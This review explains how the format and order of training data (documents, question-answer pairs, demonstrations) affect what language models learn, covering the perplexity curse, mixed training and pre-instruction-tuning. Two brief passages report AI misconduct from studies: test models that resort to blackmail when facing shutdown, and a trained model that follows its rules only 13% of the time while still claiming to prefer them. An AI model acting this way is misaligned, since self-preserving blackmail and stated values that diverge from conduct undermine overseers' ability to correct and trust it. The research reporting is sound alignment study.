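# Mixing and ordering documents, question-answer pairs and demonstrations when training language models

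## Documents, questions, demonstrations and the stages of training

A language model is a neural network that takes a stretch of text and gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word or a piece of one. Developers train it by feeding it text and adjusting its parameters so that the tokens that actually came next become more probable. A developer who wants to add something new to a model, such as last year's events or a particular character for a chat assistant, therefore has to write it as training text. The developer must also decide what kind of text to write and when in training to use it.

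These decisions have large effects. Researchers have trained models that can reproduce an article word for word but cannot answer a simple question about it. They then got much better answers by training on the same articles and questions in a different order.

### One fact and one trait, written three ways

Suppose that the fictional Varden Bridge opened in 1931, and that the fictional AI assistant Marlow admits its mistakes before anyone notices them. A developer could write each of these facts into training data in three formats.

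| Format | The fact | The trait |
|---|---|---|
| Declarative document | A local history contains the lines "The Varden Bridge crosses the river at Ostrel. Hanna Brill designed it. It opened in 1931." | A magazine profile contains the line "Marlow tells people about its own mistakes before they find them." |
| Question-answer (QA) pair | "When did the Varden Bridge open?", with the answer "1931" | "What does Marlow do when it notices its own mistake?", with the answer "It tells the user at once" |
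| Demonstration | A user wants a year for the bridge's centenary party, and the assistant suggests 2031 | A user gives thanks for a finished budget, and the assistant replies that it has since found a wrong formula and supplies the corrected total |

For the fact, a QA pair is close to a demonstration, because answering questions is most of what the developer wants. For the trait, they differ more, because the QA pair trains the model to describe Marlow, while the demonstration trains it to behave that way without ever naming the behavior.

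Documents and QA pairs also differ in how much they cover. Kou, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Inject, Align, Recover* that QA pairs match the format of the eventual test but cover only the facts somebody thought to ask about. Documents cover far more but give the model no practice at answering.

### Two losses and a mask

Training minimises a number, the loss, that measures how badly the model predicted the text. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, use the two standard forms. For a document $d$ of $|d|$ tokens, the loss is the average negative log-likelihood over all of them:

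$$L_d = -\frac{1}{|d|}\sum_{t}\log P(d_t \mid d_{<t})$$

Here $d_{<t}$ stands for everything before token $t$. Each term is zero if the model gave the true token a probability of 1, and grows as that probability falls. For a question $q$ with answer $a$, the sum runs over the answer only:

$$L_a = -\frac{1}{|a|}\sum_{t}\log P(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Practitioners call this masking the prompt. The question still shapes the model's prediction of the answer, but the loss doesn't reward the model for predicting that someone would ask about the Varden Bridge. In the document, by contrast, every token is a target, so the model has to learn that "Brill" follows "Hanna" just as much as it has to learn the date. The date is therefore a small part of the document's loss but all of the QA pair's loss. Demonstrations work the same way over several turns. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (2023) gives a formula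 in which every assistant turn counts toward the loss and every user turn has weight zero.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual reason for masking the prompt: loss on the prompt wastes training signal and can lead the model to memorise prompts instead of learning to respond to them. It is less clear whether full masking is best. *Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2024) uses a prompt loss weight that ranges from 0 (masked) to 1 (unmasked). OpenAI's fine-tuning service let users set this weight, with a default of 0.01, until January 2024. *Instruction Tuning With Loss Over Instructions* (2024) reports that the effect of also training on the prompt depends on how long the prompts are relative to the answers and on the number of examples.

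The largest test, in *On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues, 2025), trained 525 models, using 35 combinations of prompt weight and response weight for each pairing of five base models with three datasets. Conventional masking never had the best average score in any of the 15 pairings, and the best combination beat it by about 6.5% on average. This is weaker evidence against masking than it appears. If all 35 settings were equally good and chance picked the winners, any given setting would still win none of the 15 comparisons about two times in three, and choosing the winner after seeing the scores inflates its margin. Still, a few of the gaps are too large to dismiss. Mistral-7B, trained on one of the datasets, scored 53.2 with conventional masking and 64.0 with the best combination. Masking is often fine but sometimes seems to hurt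 performance, so comparisons of two training orders should use the same masking in both.

The method of averaging can also spoil a comparison. Both formulas average within a single example. If the trainer then averages over examples, a five-token answer counts as much as a 500-token article. If the trainer instead averages over all the unmasked tokens in a batch, as Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) do in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, the article counts a hundred times more. "Half documents, half questions" could therefore mean half the examples or half the tokens. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, may also differ. Jiang and colleagues started at 3e-5 for documents and 5e-6 for QA pairs, because a batch of short answers contains fewer tokens to learn from.

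### The usual order of stages

Pretraining comes first, uses by far the most text, and applies the loss $L_d$ to all of it. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents a complete pipeline from the Allen Institute for AI, in which pretraining used up to 5.9 trillion tokens.

Midtraining continues with the same kind of loss on a smaller, more selective mixture. In Olmo 3, midtraining used 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and general-knowledge QA. A stage on long documents followed.

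Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the model to imitate the assistant's side of demonstrations, with the prompts excluded from the loss. During this stage, the text predictor starts to behave like an assistant.

Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse, and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. The common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO).

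Reinforcement learning (RL) comes last. The model writes its own responses, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely.

*Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes the same sequence for a more recent open model, so the order has been fairly stable. The loss changes between stages. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which reran the later stages of the earlier OLMo 2, lists cross-entropy (the average negative log-likelihood) for midtraining, cross-entropy on assistant tokens for SFT, then DPO, then a policy gradient, the standard RL update.

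The stages of training overlap more than their names suggest. Liu, Neubig and Xiong (2025) note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* that midtraining has no standard definition. They define it as an intermediate phase that blends specialised data with general pretraining data, and treat continued pretraining as the limiting case with no general data. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately put instruction data and reasoning traces into midtraining, well before SFT. So real pipelines rarely put all the documents before all the demonstrations, even when their diagrams show that order.

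Training on persona documents, which describe the character a model should have, usually comes between pretraining and SFT. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment midtraining as training a pretrained model on documents with alignment-relevant content and no user/assistant formatting. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this at Anthropic called synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The researchers train a base model on model-written articles and stories about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of Claude's values and character, before chat-formatted SFT.

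Song and colleagues argue that the stages need not be separate. They write pretraining, midtraining, SFT and suitable forms of RL, but not preference training, as one likelihood loss in which only the token weights differ: 1 on ordinary text and demonstrated responses, 0 on prompts, and a weight computed from the reward on the model's own outputs. With pass-or-fail rewards, a wrong output gets a weight of 0 and a right one gets $1/\hat p$, where $\hat p$ is the fraction of the model's attempts at that prompt that succeeded, so a success on a hard prompt counts for more. Each data source $s$ has a share $\lambda_{s,t}$ of the mixture at training step $t$, and the shares sum to 1. Choosing an order for the stages then means choosing how these shares change over time. Conventional staging is the special case in which one source at a time has a share of 1.

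### Why a model can recite and still not answer

Perplexity, defined as $\exp(L_d)$, is the usual measure of how well a model has learned a document. A perplexity of 20 means the model is on average as unsure as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. A perplexity of 1 means it predicts every token with certainty and could recite the text.

Jiang and colleagues trained Llama-2 7B, an open model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles about films of 2023 until the articles' perplexity reached 1. The share of questions about those articles that the model answered correctly rose from 9.5% to 27.6%, and SFT on QA pairs about other films raised it to 30.3%. Before any of this training, the model answered 72.2% of the questions correctly when given the article in the prompt, so most of them could be answered from the text. A model with ten times the parameters reached 46.4% after both training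 steps. Jiang and colleagues use the term "perplexity curse" for this limited ability to answer questions about documents even after their perplexity has been minimized.

The bridge example shows how this can happen. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts the date after seeing all the text before it: the river, Ostrel, Hanna Brill and "It opened in". The question gives only the name of the bridge. A model can reduce the loss on "1931" to zero by associating the date with the words just before it, or with the architect, without associating it with the Varden Bridge, and $L_d$ does not distinguish these solutions. Similarly, in one of the film articles, the sentence that names the editor of *Oppenheimer* does not mention the film.

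In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) distinguish memorisation from knowledge extraction. Memorisation is the ability to reproduce the training text. Knowledge extraction is the ability to answer a question about something that appeared only in training documents, without having the document at hand. Their example is a model that completes "Abraham Lincoln was born in" but fails on "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?" In their experiments with invented biographies, models trained on a single biography per person memorised the text almost perfectly but could extract almost no knowledge from it.

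How well a model can use a fact it has memorized depends a good deal on the question. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, taught models new biomedical and academic facts directly as QA pairs. The models recalled single facts more than 97% of the time. When a question required chaining two facts (find the gene, then the drug that targets it), accuracy fell to between 5% and 18%, depending on the model and the subject. The models did contain the information needed, since copying the internal representation of the question's subject from one layer to another raised one 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biomedical chains from 12% to 50%. That figure is a ceiling because it uses whichever layers worked best. Accuracy was much higher, at 77% or more, on questions that asked what two facts had in common.

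A similar problem arises when training a model's character. Baines and colleagues trained a model on 190 million tokens about the Charter, a set of rules for a fictional shipping dispatcher, and then on 8,192 demonstrations in which following the Charter and maximising profit led to the same choice. When the two conflicted, the model followed the Charter 90% of the time. Replacing 164 of those demonstrations with ones that favoured profit produced a second model that followed it only 13% of the time. Both models knew the clauses about equally well in conversation and claimed to prefer rule-following at similar rates. The documents had clearly influenced the first model's conduct, but asking the second model about the Charter would not have revealed that this influence was gone.

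Kutasov and colleagues also worried that a model might memorise a constitution without acting on it, but their results were more encouraging. Across their experimental models, those that recalled the constitution better tended to blackmail less in a test scenario where the model faces shutdown. However, the models were trained on different amounts of constitutional text, so the additional training could have improved recall and conduct separately.

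### The possible arrangements

Write D1 and Q1 for the document and the questions about one item, such as the bridge, and D2 and Q2 for the next.

| Arrangement | What the model meets, in order | Remarks |
|---|---|---|
| Documents, then questions | D1 D2 …, then Q1 Q2 … | The standard recipe: continued pretraining, then SFT |
| Questions, then documents | Q1 Q2 …, then D1 D2 … | The simplest form of pre-instruction-tuning |
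| Shuffled together | D2 Q1 Q2 D1 …, at random | Mixed training |
| Interleaved item by item | Q1 D1 Q2 D2 …, then the same again on each pass | Questions can also follow their document |
| Grouped by item | Q1 Q1 Q1 D1 D1 D1, then Q2 Q2 Q2 D2 D2 D2 | All repeats of one item come before the next |

Jiang and colleagues compared all five. For a persona, demonstrations replace the questions, but they are harder to match item by item because one line about admitting mistakes applies to thousands of possible conversations.

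The table leaves out the split between practice items and target items, which every serious experiment needs. If the model has trained on a test question, a right answer shows only that it remembers the answer. Researchers therefore train it on both documents and questions for the practice items but only on documents for the target items, then test it with questions about the target items. A full description of an arrangement has to include where the target documents go. They come before the practice questions in the standard recipe and last in pre-instruction-tuning, so switching from one to the other also changes how recently the model has read the documents it is tested on.

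Comparisons also need to control for the training budget. Kou and colleagues compared training on documents followed by QA pairs with training on QA pairs alone, then gave the QA-only models extra passes until the token counts matched. On one corpus, the extra passes alone added 4.9 points of accuracy for one model and 4.4 for another. On a second corpus, they didn't help one model and made the other worse. Without this control, readers could have attributed gains from longer training to the documents.

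The practical question is which arrangement makes the content most usable when the data and the budget stay the same. This is straightforward to test for facts, because the model either answers 1931 or it doesn't. The same arrangement may not be best for character, because nobody can write down the right answer for every situation in which Marlow might have made a mistake, and because the training that follows the documents can change the model's behavior without changing how it describes itself.

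## Mixing questions with documents from the start

Mixed training shuffles documents and QA pairs together, so the model practises answering questions while it is still learning the facts. The best-known case for it comes from Allen-Zhu and Li, who wanted to know whether a model that answers a question extracted the answer from a document or had already seen the question in training. This is very hard to tell with a model trained on the internet, because nobody can list every question in its training data. They therefore trained their model only on text about people they had invented.

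### The biography experiment

The dataset covers 100,000 fictional people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and city of work. A program drew the attributes at random, except for the city of work, which is where the employer has its headquarters. Each person has one six-sentence biography of about 73 tokens, with the facts always in the same order and the name only in the first sentence. Each sentence comes from a pool of roughly 50 templates. In a second, more natural version, the language model Llama wrote each biography from the same facts.

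Each person also has six questions, one per attribute, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" Only an exact match counts as correct. The training data contains everyone's biography but questions about only half of the people, and the test uses questions about the other half.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained small transformers from scratch on this material, with 124 million parameters for the template biographies and 302 million for the Llama-written ones. The sequential models trained on all the biographies and then on the questions. For the mixed models, each 512-token training sequence covered randomly chosen people and contained either only biographies or only QA pairs, so a question never appeared in the same sequence as the biography that answers it.

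| Training | Template biographies | Llama-written biographies |
|---|---|---|
| Biographies, then questions | 9.7% | 10.0% |
| Mixed from the start | 86.6% | 77.7% |

The sequential model did poorly on the test half even though it had learned its training material. It predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy, and after full fine-tuning on the questions, it answered those about the practice half almost perfectly. A model with 682 million parameters, trained for 1,350 passes over the biographies, did no better on the test half. Forgetting also explains little of the failure, since test accuracy improved only slightly when Allen-Zhu and Li fine-tuned with LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them.

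This is close to a clean test of arrangement, because both models trained on the same biographies and questions. The amount of training differed, but the sequential model had more exposure to the template biographies, with about 540 passes through them. The mixed model trained for the same number of steps but spent 80% of its tokens on questions, so it made only about 110 passes. It could still use far more of the information in the biographies.

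Mixing is not the only cure. The sequential order reached 96.6% when each person had five differently worded biographies with shuffled sentences.

### What the model learns first

Allen-Zhu and Li tracked accuracy separately for the two halves of the population while the mixed model trained. The improvements came in this order:

1. The model quickly learned to answer questions about the practice half.
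2. It then became good at predicting the attributes in the biographies of those same people.
3. After a considerable delay, it became good at predicting the attributes in the other half's biographies.
4. Last, its answers to questions about the other half improved.

They compare this to a student who prepares for a test from past papers and then looks up the answers in the textbook. For the practice half, the model learned the facts from the questions and then connected them to the biographies, rather than learning the facts from the biographies and using the questions to practice retrieving them, as one might have expected.

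To see why this matters, they examined where a model stores a fact using probes, small classifiers trained to read an attribute off a model's internal state while the model stays almost entirely frozen. In a model trained only on the single-template biographies, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time at earlier points in the biography and became almost perfect only at the token just before the employer's name. As in the bridge example, the model had tied the fact to the text before it, which a question doesn't supply. With five shuffled rewrites per person, the probes could read all six attributes almost perfectly from little more than the person's name, before the biography had stated any of them.

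A second probe took only the name as input, and its accuracy closely tracked how well the model answered questions after fine-tuning. So in these experiments, a fact was extractable to the extent that the model had attached it to the person's name. The sequential model's one partial success fits this account. It answered 33% of the birth date questions, far more than for the other attributes, and the birth date is the only fact that comes straight after the name.

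These probes examined only models trained on biographies alone, so they explain the failure of the sequential order better than the success of mixing. Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) investigated why mixing works in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*. They fine-tuned three pretrained models of 2.8 to 4 billion parameters on biographies of 10,000 invented people, again with questions about half of them. Mixing beat the sequential order by more than 38 points, although both kinds of model had stored the biographies and learned the practice answers. The effect therefore isn't limited to tiny models trained from scratch.

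They then compared the model's internal state when it is about to state a fact in a biography, $h^{\text{bio}}$, with its state when it is about to answer the matching question, $h^{\text{qa}}$:

$$\text{consistency} = \cos\left(h^{\text{qa}}U,\; h^{\text{bio}}U\right)$$

Here $U$ keeps only the directions that matter for recalling the fact, and the cosine is 1 when the two states point the same way. For the occupation attribute, 76% of the mixed model's cases were above the threshold that separated successful from failed recall, compared with 20% of the sequential model's. The separation between successful and failed recall is less impressive than it looks, because Zhang and colleagues chose $U$ partly to produce it.

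Another of their measurements doesn't depend on that choice. They cut a biography down to the name and the words that introduce the attribute ("Meghan Charles was involved in work as"), then checked how well a probe could still predict the occupation. The shortened text contains the same information as a question, namely the name and the type of fact. The probe's accuracy on it was 81.6% of its accuracy on the full preceding text for the mixed model, and 47.8% for the sequential model.

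They propose that mixed training pushes the model towards one internal route to each fact that serves both formats, because it minimises the document loss and the question loss together. The gradients, which are the directions in which each loss pushes the model's internal state, are consistent with this. In the mixed model, the gradients of the two losses stayed closely aligned throughout training for the facts it went on to recall. In sequential training, they diverged during the document stage and never aligned as closely afterwards.

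### The share of questions

Allen-Zhu and Li used 80% of tokens for questions, which is a very high share. When they varied the share, more questions led to better accuracy on the test half, especially when the biographies had little variety. They kept the length of training fixed, so accuracy improved even though each biography appeared less often.

Copying the 80% figure without considering how these biographies differ from real articles would be a mistake. Six questions cover everything worth knowing in each biography, and the test uses the same six. A real article contains many facts that no question will cover, and a larger share of questions leaves fewer training tokens for the article, the only text that states those facts.

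Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Mixed Training*, give better guidance for real documents. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on material generated from 265 long stories and tested it on a reading comprehension benchmark without showing it the stories. When they trained only on generated QA pairs, or only on generated documents that restated the stories, scores levelled off as the data grew to hundreds of millions of tokens. The best of these runs remained 4.6% (in relative terms) below retrieval-augmented generation, in which the original model is given relevant passages when it answers. With a 1:1 mixture of QA pairs and documents by tokens, scores kept improving up to 700 million tokens and reached 67.0%, against 65.3% for retrieval. All of these training runs included 10% ordinary web text to limit forgetting.

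The comparison holds the number of generated tokens constant, so the gain doesn't come from more data. More variety alone doesn't seem to explain it either, because Han and colleagues found that mixing three kinds of generated document barely helped. The gain seems to depend on including questions.

They also tried to separate the skill of answering questions from the extra facts that the questions contain. A model trained on story documents and questions about unrelated clinical documents did better on the stories than one trained on story documents alone. Questions about the stories themselves worked better still, so QA pairs appear to teach both the skill and extra facts. The evidence that they teach the skill is weaker, because the comparison matches the runs on story tokens only. At each point, the model with clinical questions had trained on about twice as much generated text in total.

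The answers in this recipe included a short explanation, and training on bare answers gave poor accuracy. The generated text also named the story or document it came from, and leaving out the name lowered accuracy in early trials. This fits the probing results, since a model can hardly link a fact to a name that the text doesn't mention.

### When the documents are too small a part of the mixture

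In the biography experiments, all the training text was about the invented people. A developer who adds documents to a general pretraining corpus also has to consider their share of the total. Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, mixed synthetic biographies into web text and found that learning can begin abruptly as this share rises. A 410-million-parameter model trained on 1.28 million biographies memorised almost none of them when they made up 30% of the data or less. At 40%, it completed about 80% of the facts correctly.

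Longer training hardly helped below the threshold. At a 20% share, a 70-million-parameter model still had near-zero accuracy after training on each biography about 3,000 times.

Gu and colleagues explain this as a competition for limited capacity. In simplified form, suppose that one more unit of capacity would lower the loss on biographies by $b$ or the loss on web text by $w$. If biographies make up a share $r$ of the data, storing them pays off only when

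$$r\,b > (1-r)\,w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad r > \frac{w}{b+w}.$$

Larger models have already learned most of what is easy to learn from web text, so $w$ is smaller and the threshold is lower. The 30% and 40% figures are therefore specific to very small models and very large sets of facts, and don't apply directly to a modern model. The same argument suggests that dropping some of the documents can help. If the share stays fixed, each remaining fact appears more often, which raises $b$. In the paper's experiments, models trained on a random subset of the biographies memorised significantly more of them than models trained on the full set.

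These experiments tested whether the model could complete a sentence from a biography, not whether it could answer a question. But a model has to store a fact before it can extract it, so mixing in questions won't help if the documents fall below the threshold.

### Instruction data in large pretraining runs

Developers of large models now routinely put questions and instructions into pretraining, but seldom in a way that tests whether this helps. *HyperCLOVA X 32B Think* (2026) describes a Korean and English model from the company NAVER that was pretrained in four stages. Instruction-response pairs made up none of the data in the first stage, 0.1% in the second, 1.0% in the third and 32.5% in the last. Over the same stages, general text fell from 79.4% to 17.0%, the shares of code and mathematics rose, and NAVER lengthened the context and changed the learning rate. The paper is good evidence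 that a serious developer thinks late mixing is worthwhile, but its account of pretraining includes no comparison run with a different instruction share, so we can't tell how much the mixing contributed.

The schedule also differs from Allen-Zhu and Li's design. Almost all of the instruction data arrived after the 6 trillion tokens of the first stage, so for most of the text in that stage, the model's training was closer to documents first and questions later. A corpus that large states many facts in many different ways, which may be why this order does less damage.

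In *FineInstructions*, Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch (2026) pretrained 1.8-billion-parameter models on instruction-answer pairs alone, without ordinary documents. They made the pairs from web documents, taking the answers mostly word for word from the source. When both models were trained on 300 billion tokens, the one trained on pairs scored 33.0% on MixEval, a collection of questions from many benchmarks, and the one trained on ordinary documents scored 24.0%.

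Although the two models trained on the same number of tokens, little of the gain was in knowledge. On TriviaQA, which asks for facts from memory, the scores were 20.9% and 20.4%. The large gains were on DROP, where the passage is in the prompt (38.0% against 13.6%), and on the multiple-choice test MMLU (45.2% against 28.0%). The model trained on documents apparently had no instruction tuning before these tests, so much of its deficit may reflect a lack of training in answering questions, which a short SFT stage might have fixed. On a smaller corpus of 23 billion tokens, however, the pairs raised the TriviaQA score from 3.2% to 13.2%. The quality filter accounts for little of the benefit, since a model trained on unfiltered pairs scored 33.3% on MixEval.

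One baseline is more relevant to mixing than the main result. It used an older method that typically appends QA pairs to the end of the document they are about. It had the best TriviaQA score of the 300-billion-token models, at 23.0%, but its lead over plain documents is only about one and a half standard errors on 1,328 questions, so this is weak evidence at most. The result agrees with that of Han and colleagues, whose mixture also beat either format alone.

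In *CLASS-IT*, Capone, Bondielli and Lenci (2025) compared merged with sequential training on two kinds of instruction data. They pretrained models of 100 and 140 million parameters on about 91 million words, then tuned them on transcribed conversations and on QA pairs about Simple Wikipedia articles, either shuffled together or one after the other. They conclude that the sequential versions did better overall, but the differences were small and varied from task to task. On the tasks with further fine-tuning, the merged version had the highest median score. Every version was trained on all the documents before any of the questions, so this result isn't evidence against mixing documents with questions.

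Two other experiments test early exposure more carefully, mainly with specialist text instead of QA pairs. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026), from the company DatologyAI, reports that models did better after fine-tuning on chemistry, music or mathematical text if the same text had also made up 1% to 5% of their pretraining data. Extra passes during fine-tuning did not make up for missing the early exposure, even when they continued for as long as they helped.

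In *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*, Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) kept the total amount of music data fixed. Their 135-million-parameter models saw a music dataset exactly once, either entirely in a dedicated stage after pretraining or with some of it mixed into pretraining. Saving all of it for the later stage gave the best result right after that stage. But after further fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen some of the music data early retained more of it. Early exposure also improved retention of FLAN, a collection of instructions, but in those runs the early data was added to the full later training, so the models saw more instruction data in total.

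Comparing arrangements straight after training can therefore favour the late arrangement even when the early one would hold up better after the next stage.

### When to mix, and what ratio to try first

Mixing is a good default when the documents and a fair number of questions about them are available before training starts. It is most valuable when each fact appears in only one or two documents, because the sequential order did worst there. It doesn't require pretraining from scratch, since Zhang and colleagues and Han and colleagues both started from pretrained models. The case for mixing is weaker when the documents already state each fact in many ways, or when the questions would cover only a narrow slice of the documents' content. Jiang and colleagues' later tests of the same idea on Llama-2 also suggest that shuffling is not always the best way to combine documents and questions.

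For continued training on a limited set of documents, a sensible first run has roughly 45% documents, 45% question-answer pairs and 10% general text, counted in tokens. Han and colleagues compared an equal mixture of documents and questions with each alone, but not with other ratios, so this is only a starting point. If the model can complete sentences from the documents but can't answer questions about them, the next run should raise the question share towards 80% and keep the total number of tokens unchanged. If it can't complete the sentences either, the next run should instead give the documents a larger share of the tokens or use fewer documents.

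When the material goes into a long pretraining run, the number of repeats matters as well as the share. A dataset of $D$ tokens that makes up a share $\delta$ of a run of $T$ tokens appears $T\delta/D$ times. In *The Finetuner's Fallacy*, a 300-million-token dataset that made up 5% of a 200-billion-token run appeared about 33 times. The best share fell as the run got longer, because too many repeats lead to overfitting. A share that worked in a short pilot can therefore be too high for the full run.

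## Training on questions before documents

Mixed training helps, but it is hard to tell why when all the data are in random order. Jiang and colleagues suspected that a model learns more from an article if it has already learned what people ask about articles of that kind, so they trained on the questions first. They call this method pre-instruction-tuning (PIT).

### The procedure

The data come from Wikipedia articles in the category "2023", chosen because Llama-2 had probably seen little of their content. Jiang and colleagues used only the first section of each article. They had a language model write roughly five questions with short answers per article, and told it to name the article's subject in every question. They kept 1,720 film articles for practice and 256 as targets.

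The best version of the method runs as follows:

1. Train on the practice questions alone, at an initial learning rate of 5e-6.
2. Train on the practice questions together with the practice articles, for three passes.
3. Train on the target articles at an initial rate of 3e-5, for ten passes with the 7-billion-parameter model or five with the 70-billion one. A set of 64 QA pairs stays in the data, because models that read raw articles for many passes stop following the question-and-answer format.
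4. Ask the questions about the target articles, without the articles in the prompt, and count exact matches.

Plain PIT skips the first step. Jiang and colleagues call the full version PIT++.

| Training | Llama-2 7B | Llama-2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.5% | 17.2% |
| Target documents only | 27.6% | 41.7% |
| All documents, then practice questions | 30.3% | 46.4% |
| Everything mixed | 39.4% | 57.1% |
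| Practice questions, then target documents | 28.6% | 49.7% |
| Practice questions, then practice documents, then target documents | 32.5% | 54.6% |
| PIT | 45.4% | 62.7% |
| PIT++ | 48.1% | not reported |
| None, but with the article in the prompt | 72.2% | 78.2% |

PIT++ closes about 42% of the gap between the standard recipe and putting the article in the prompt. For the larger model, plain PIT closes about half of the gap.

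The test has roughly 1,260 questions, so the standard error is about 1.4 points on one score and about 2 points on the difference between two. PIT's 15-point lead over the standard recipe is far larger than that, but the 2.7-point difference between PIT and PIT++ could be due to chance. Jiang and colleagues report only one score per setting.

### What the perplexity curse does and doesn't mean

In these experiments, accuracy kept rising as the perplexity of the target articles approached 1, so driving perplexity down is not a mistake, despite the name "perplexity curse." Even among runs that had reached 1, those with more passes or a higher learning rate usually answered more questions correctly, though a rate of 5e-5 was too high. Jiang and colleagues hypothesize that the more aggressive runs relied less on misleading patterns in the text.

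If a developer stops training as soon as the document loss looks good, the model will probably gain less usable knowledge than it could have. But training longer has a drawback, because the model's accuracy on Natural Questions, an older set of general-knowledge questions, fell as it learned the new articles.

The standard recipe also did much better here than in the biography experiments, where models trained from scratch could extract almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues attribute the difference to Llama-2's pretraining, which already included many questions and answers.

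### Pairing, order and spacing

Training the 7B model on practice questions alone before the target documents raised accuracy only from 27.6% to 28.6%. Adding the practice articles as a separate stage brought it to 32.5%, and training on the questions and articles together brought it to 45.4%. Most of the benefit therefore came from keeping each question and the article that answers it in the same stage. Separate stages did worse partly because the model forgot most of the practice answers while training on the articles.

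Within that stage, Jiang and colleagues tried four fixed arrangements, interleaved or grouped by item, with each item appearing three times.

| Arrangement | Questions before their article | Questions after their article |
|---|---|---|
| Interleaved | 45.9% | 43.2% |
| Grouped | 38.2% | 27.2% |

Putting the questions first added 11.0 points in the grouped arrangement but only 2.7 in the interleaved one. The second comparison can't really test whether order still matters much once the items are interleaved.

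Even in the "after" version, the model has already trained on an item's questions when it trains on the article for the second and third times. In the grouped "after" version, the article always comes before its questions, and the model scores 27.2%, no better than one with no practice data.

Spacing matters about as much as order. Interleaving beat grouping by 7.7 points when the questions came first in both cases. A random shuffle scored 45.4%, within half a point of the best fixed arrangement, so there is little reason to build a special data loader for this stage.

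Three passes were also enough. One pass gave 33.3%, five gave 45.8% and ten gave 46.5%. The benefit of starting with questions alone is less certain. The extra questions gave 48.1% when placed before the joint stage and 44.4% when placed after it. The 3.7-point difference is fair evidence for putting them first, but it comes from one model.

### Simpler explanations

The standard recipe does badly, but not because the model forgets the target articles during the final stage of questions. When Jiang and colleagues mixed those articles into the question stage, accuracy was 30.2%, against 30.3% without them.

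Another possibility is that early questions simply teach the model which words in an article matter. To imitate this effect, the researchers gave full weight in the document loss to words that appear in answers, such as the editor's name, and half weight to all other words. The correct answer then appeared somewhere in the model's output 32.7% of the time, compared with 31.6% under ordinary document training and 51.2% under PIT.

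Familiarity with film articles doesn't explain the gain either. A model trained on the practice articles and then the target articles, with no question stage, scored 26.9%.

### Transfer to other material

A developer often has questions about one kind of document but needs the model to learn from another. To test this case, Jiang and colleagues ran the practice stage on 2023 articles about subjects other than film and kept the film articles as the documents to be learned. PIT scored 36.9% with the 7B model and 55.2% with the 70B model, compared with 23.6% and 42.8% for the standard recipe. PIT's 7B score was also higher than the 30.3% that the standard recipe achieved when trained on film questions.

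They then took the 7B model that had practised on non-film articles and trained it on invented biographies like those of Allen-Zhu and Li. It answered 58.1% of the questions about them correctly, while the baseline answered 29.6%. The baseline had read the biographies without any comparable practice at answering questions, so this comparison can't separate the effect of early questions from the effect of having practice questions at all.

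Jiang and colleagues also collected 93 questions about the target films from Google's "People Also Ask" feature. The model trained with PIT answered 29.0% of them correctly and the model trained with the standard recipe 21.5%, a difference of seven questions. The result is encouraging because these questions came from real users, whereas a language model wrote both the practice and the main test questions from the same prompt, but the difference is too small to settle much. All these tests use factual questions, so whether the same order helps a model take on a character needs separate evidence.

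### Does the model learn how people will ask?

Jiang and colleagues say PIT works because the model learns how people access knowledge before it learns to store it. The grouped arrangements support this, since the same data gave very different results in the two orders. The 70B results also support it, since that model gained 8 points over document-only training just from seeing the practice questions first.

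The 7B model's results fit less well. It gained only one point from the same early questions, and adding the practice articles gained it about 17 more. This suggests that knowing the likely questions isn't enough, at least for the smaller model. It seems to learn from practice articles paired with questions how a fact buried in an article corresponds to a question. It then stores new articles in a way that suits such questions.

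Measurements by Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues suggest how this could happen. They found that the internal route shared by documents and questions lies mainly in parameters that both kinds of training update, and that mixed training produces more of these parameters. The joint stage of PIT might build such a route, which later training on the target articles then uses. This is a conjecture, because they examined mixed and two-stage models but not PIT.

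Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Effective LLM Knowledge Learning via Model Generalization*, offer a rival explanation that doesn't depend on training on questions early. A document trains the model to predict "1931" after one piece of text, and answering a question requires it to predict "1931" after a different piece. They treat these as two examples of the same supervised task, so anything that helps a model generalise from few examples should help it answer questions.

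They tested this by varying only the formatting of the documents, such as by adding quotation marks, indents or extra spaces. They also used sharpness-aware minimisation, an optimiser that steers training towards parameters where small changes don't raise the loss much. On invented biographies with one version per person, these two changes raised the exact-match accuracy of Qwen 2 1.5B from 7.1% to 43.2% before any tuning on questions. Evidently, methods other than early questions can also make documents usable.

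On film articles, the gains were at most 7.3 points. Zhu and colleagues had to regenerate the film dataset because the original isn't public, so their figures can't be compared directly with those for PIT. They also object that introducing questions early means the developer has to find a good arrangement and proportion of questions and documents. That is a fair objection to the extra work PIT requires. But Jiang and colleagues explain why reordering the same examples should change the result by 11 points, and Zhu and colleagues don't.

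### Later tests and Self-Tuning

The most informative re-run of PIT is *Self-Tuning* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2024), which introduces new sets of Wikipedia articles and questions, tests PIT on several models, and proposes an extension of it.

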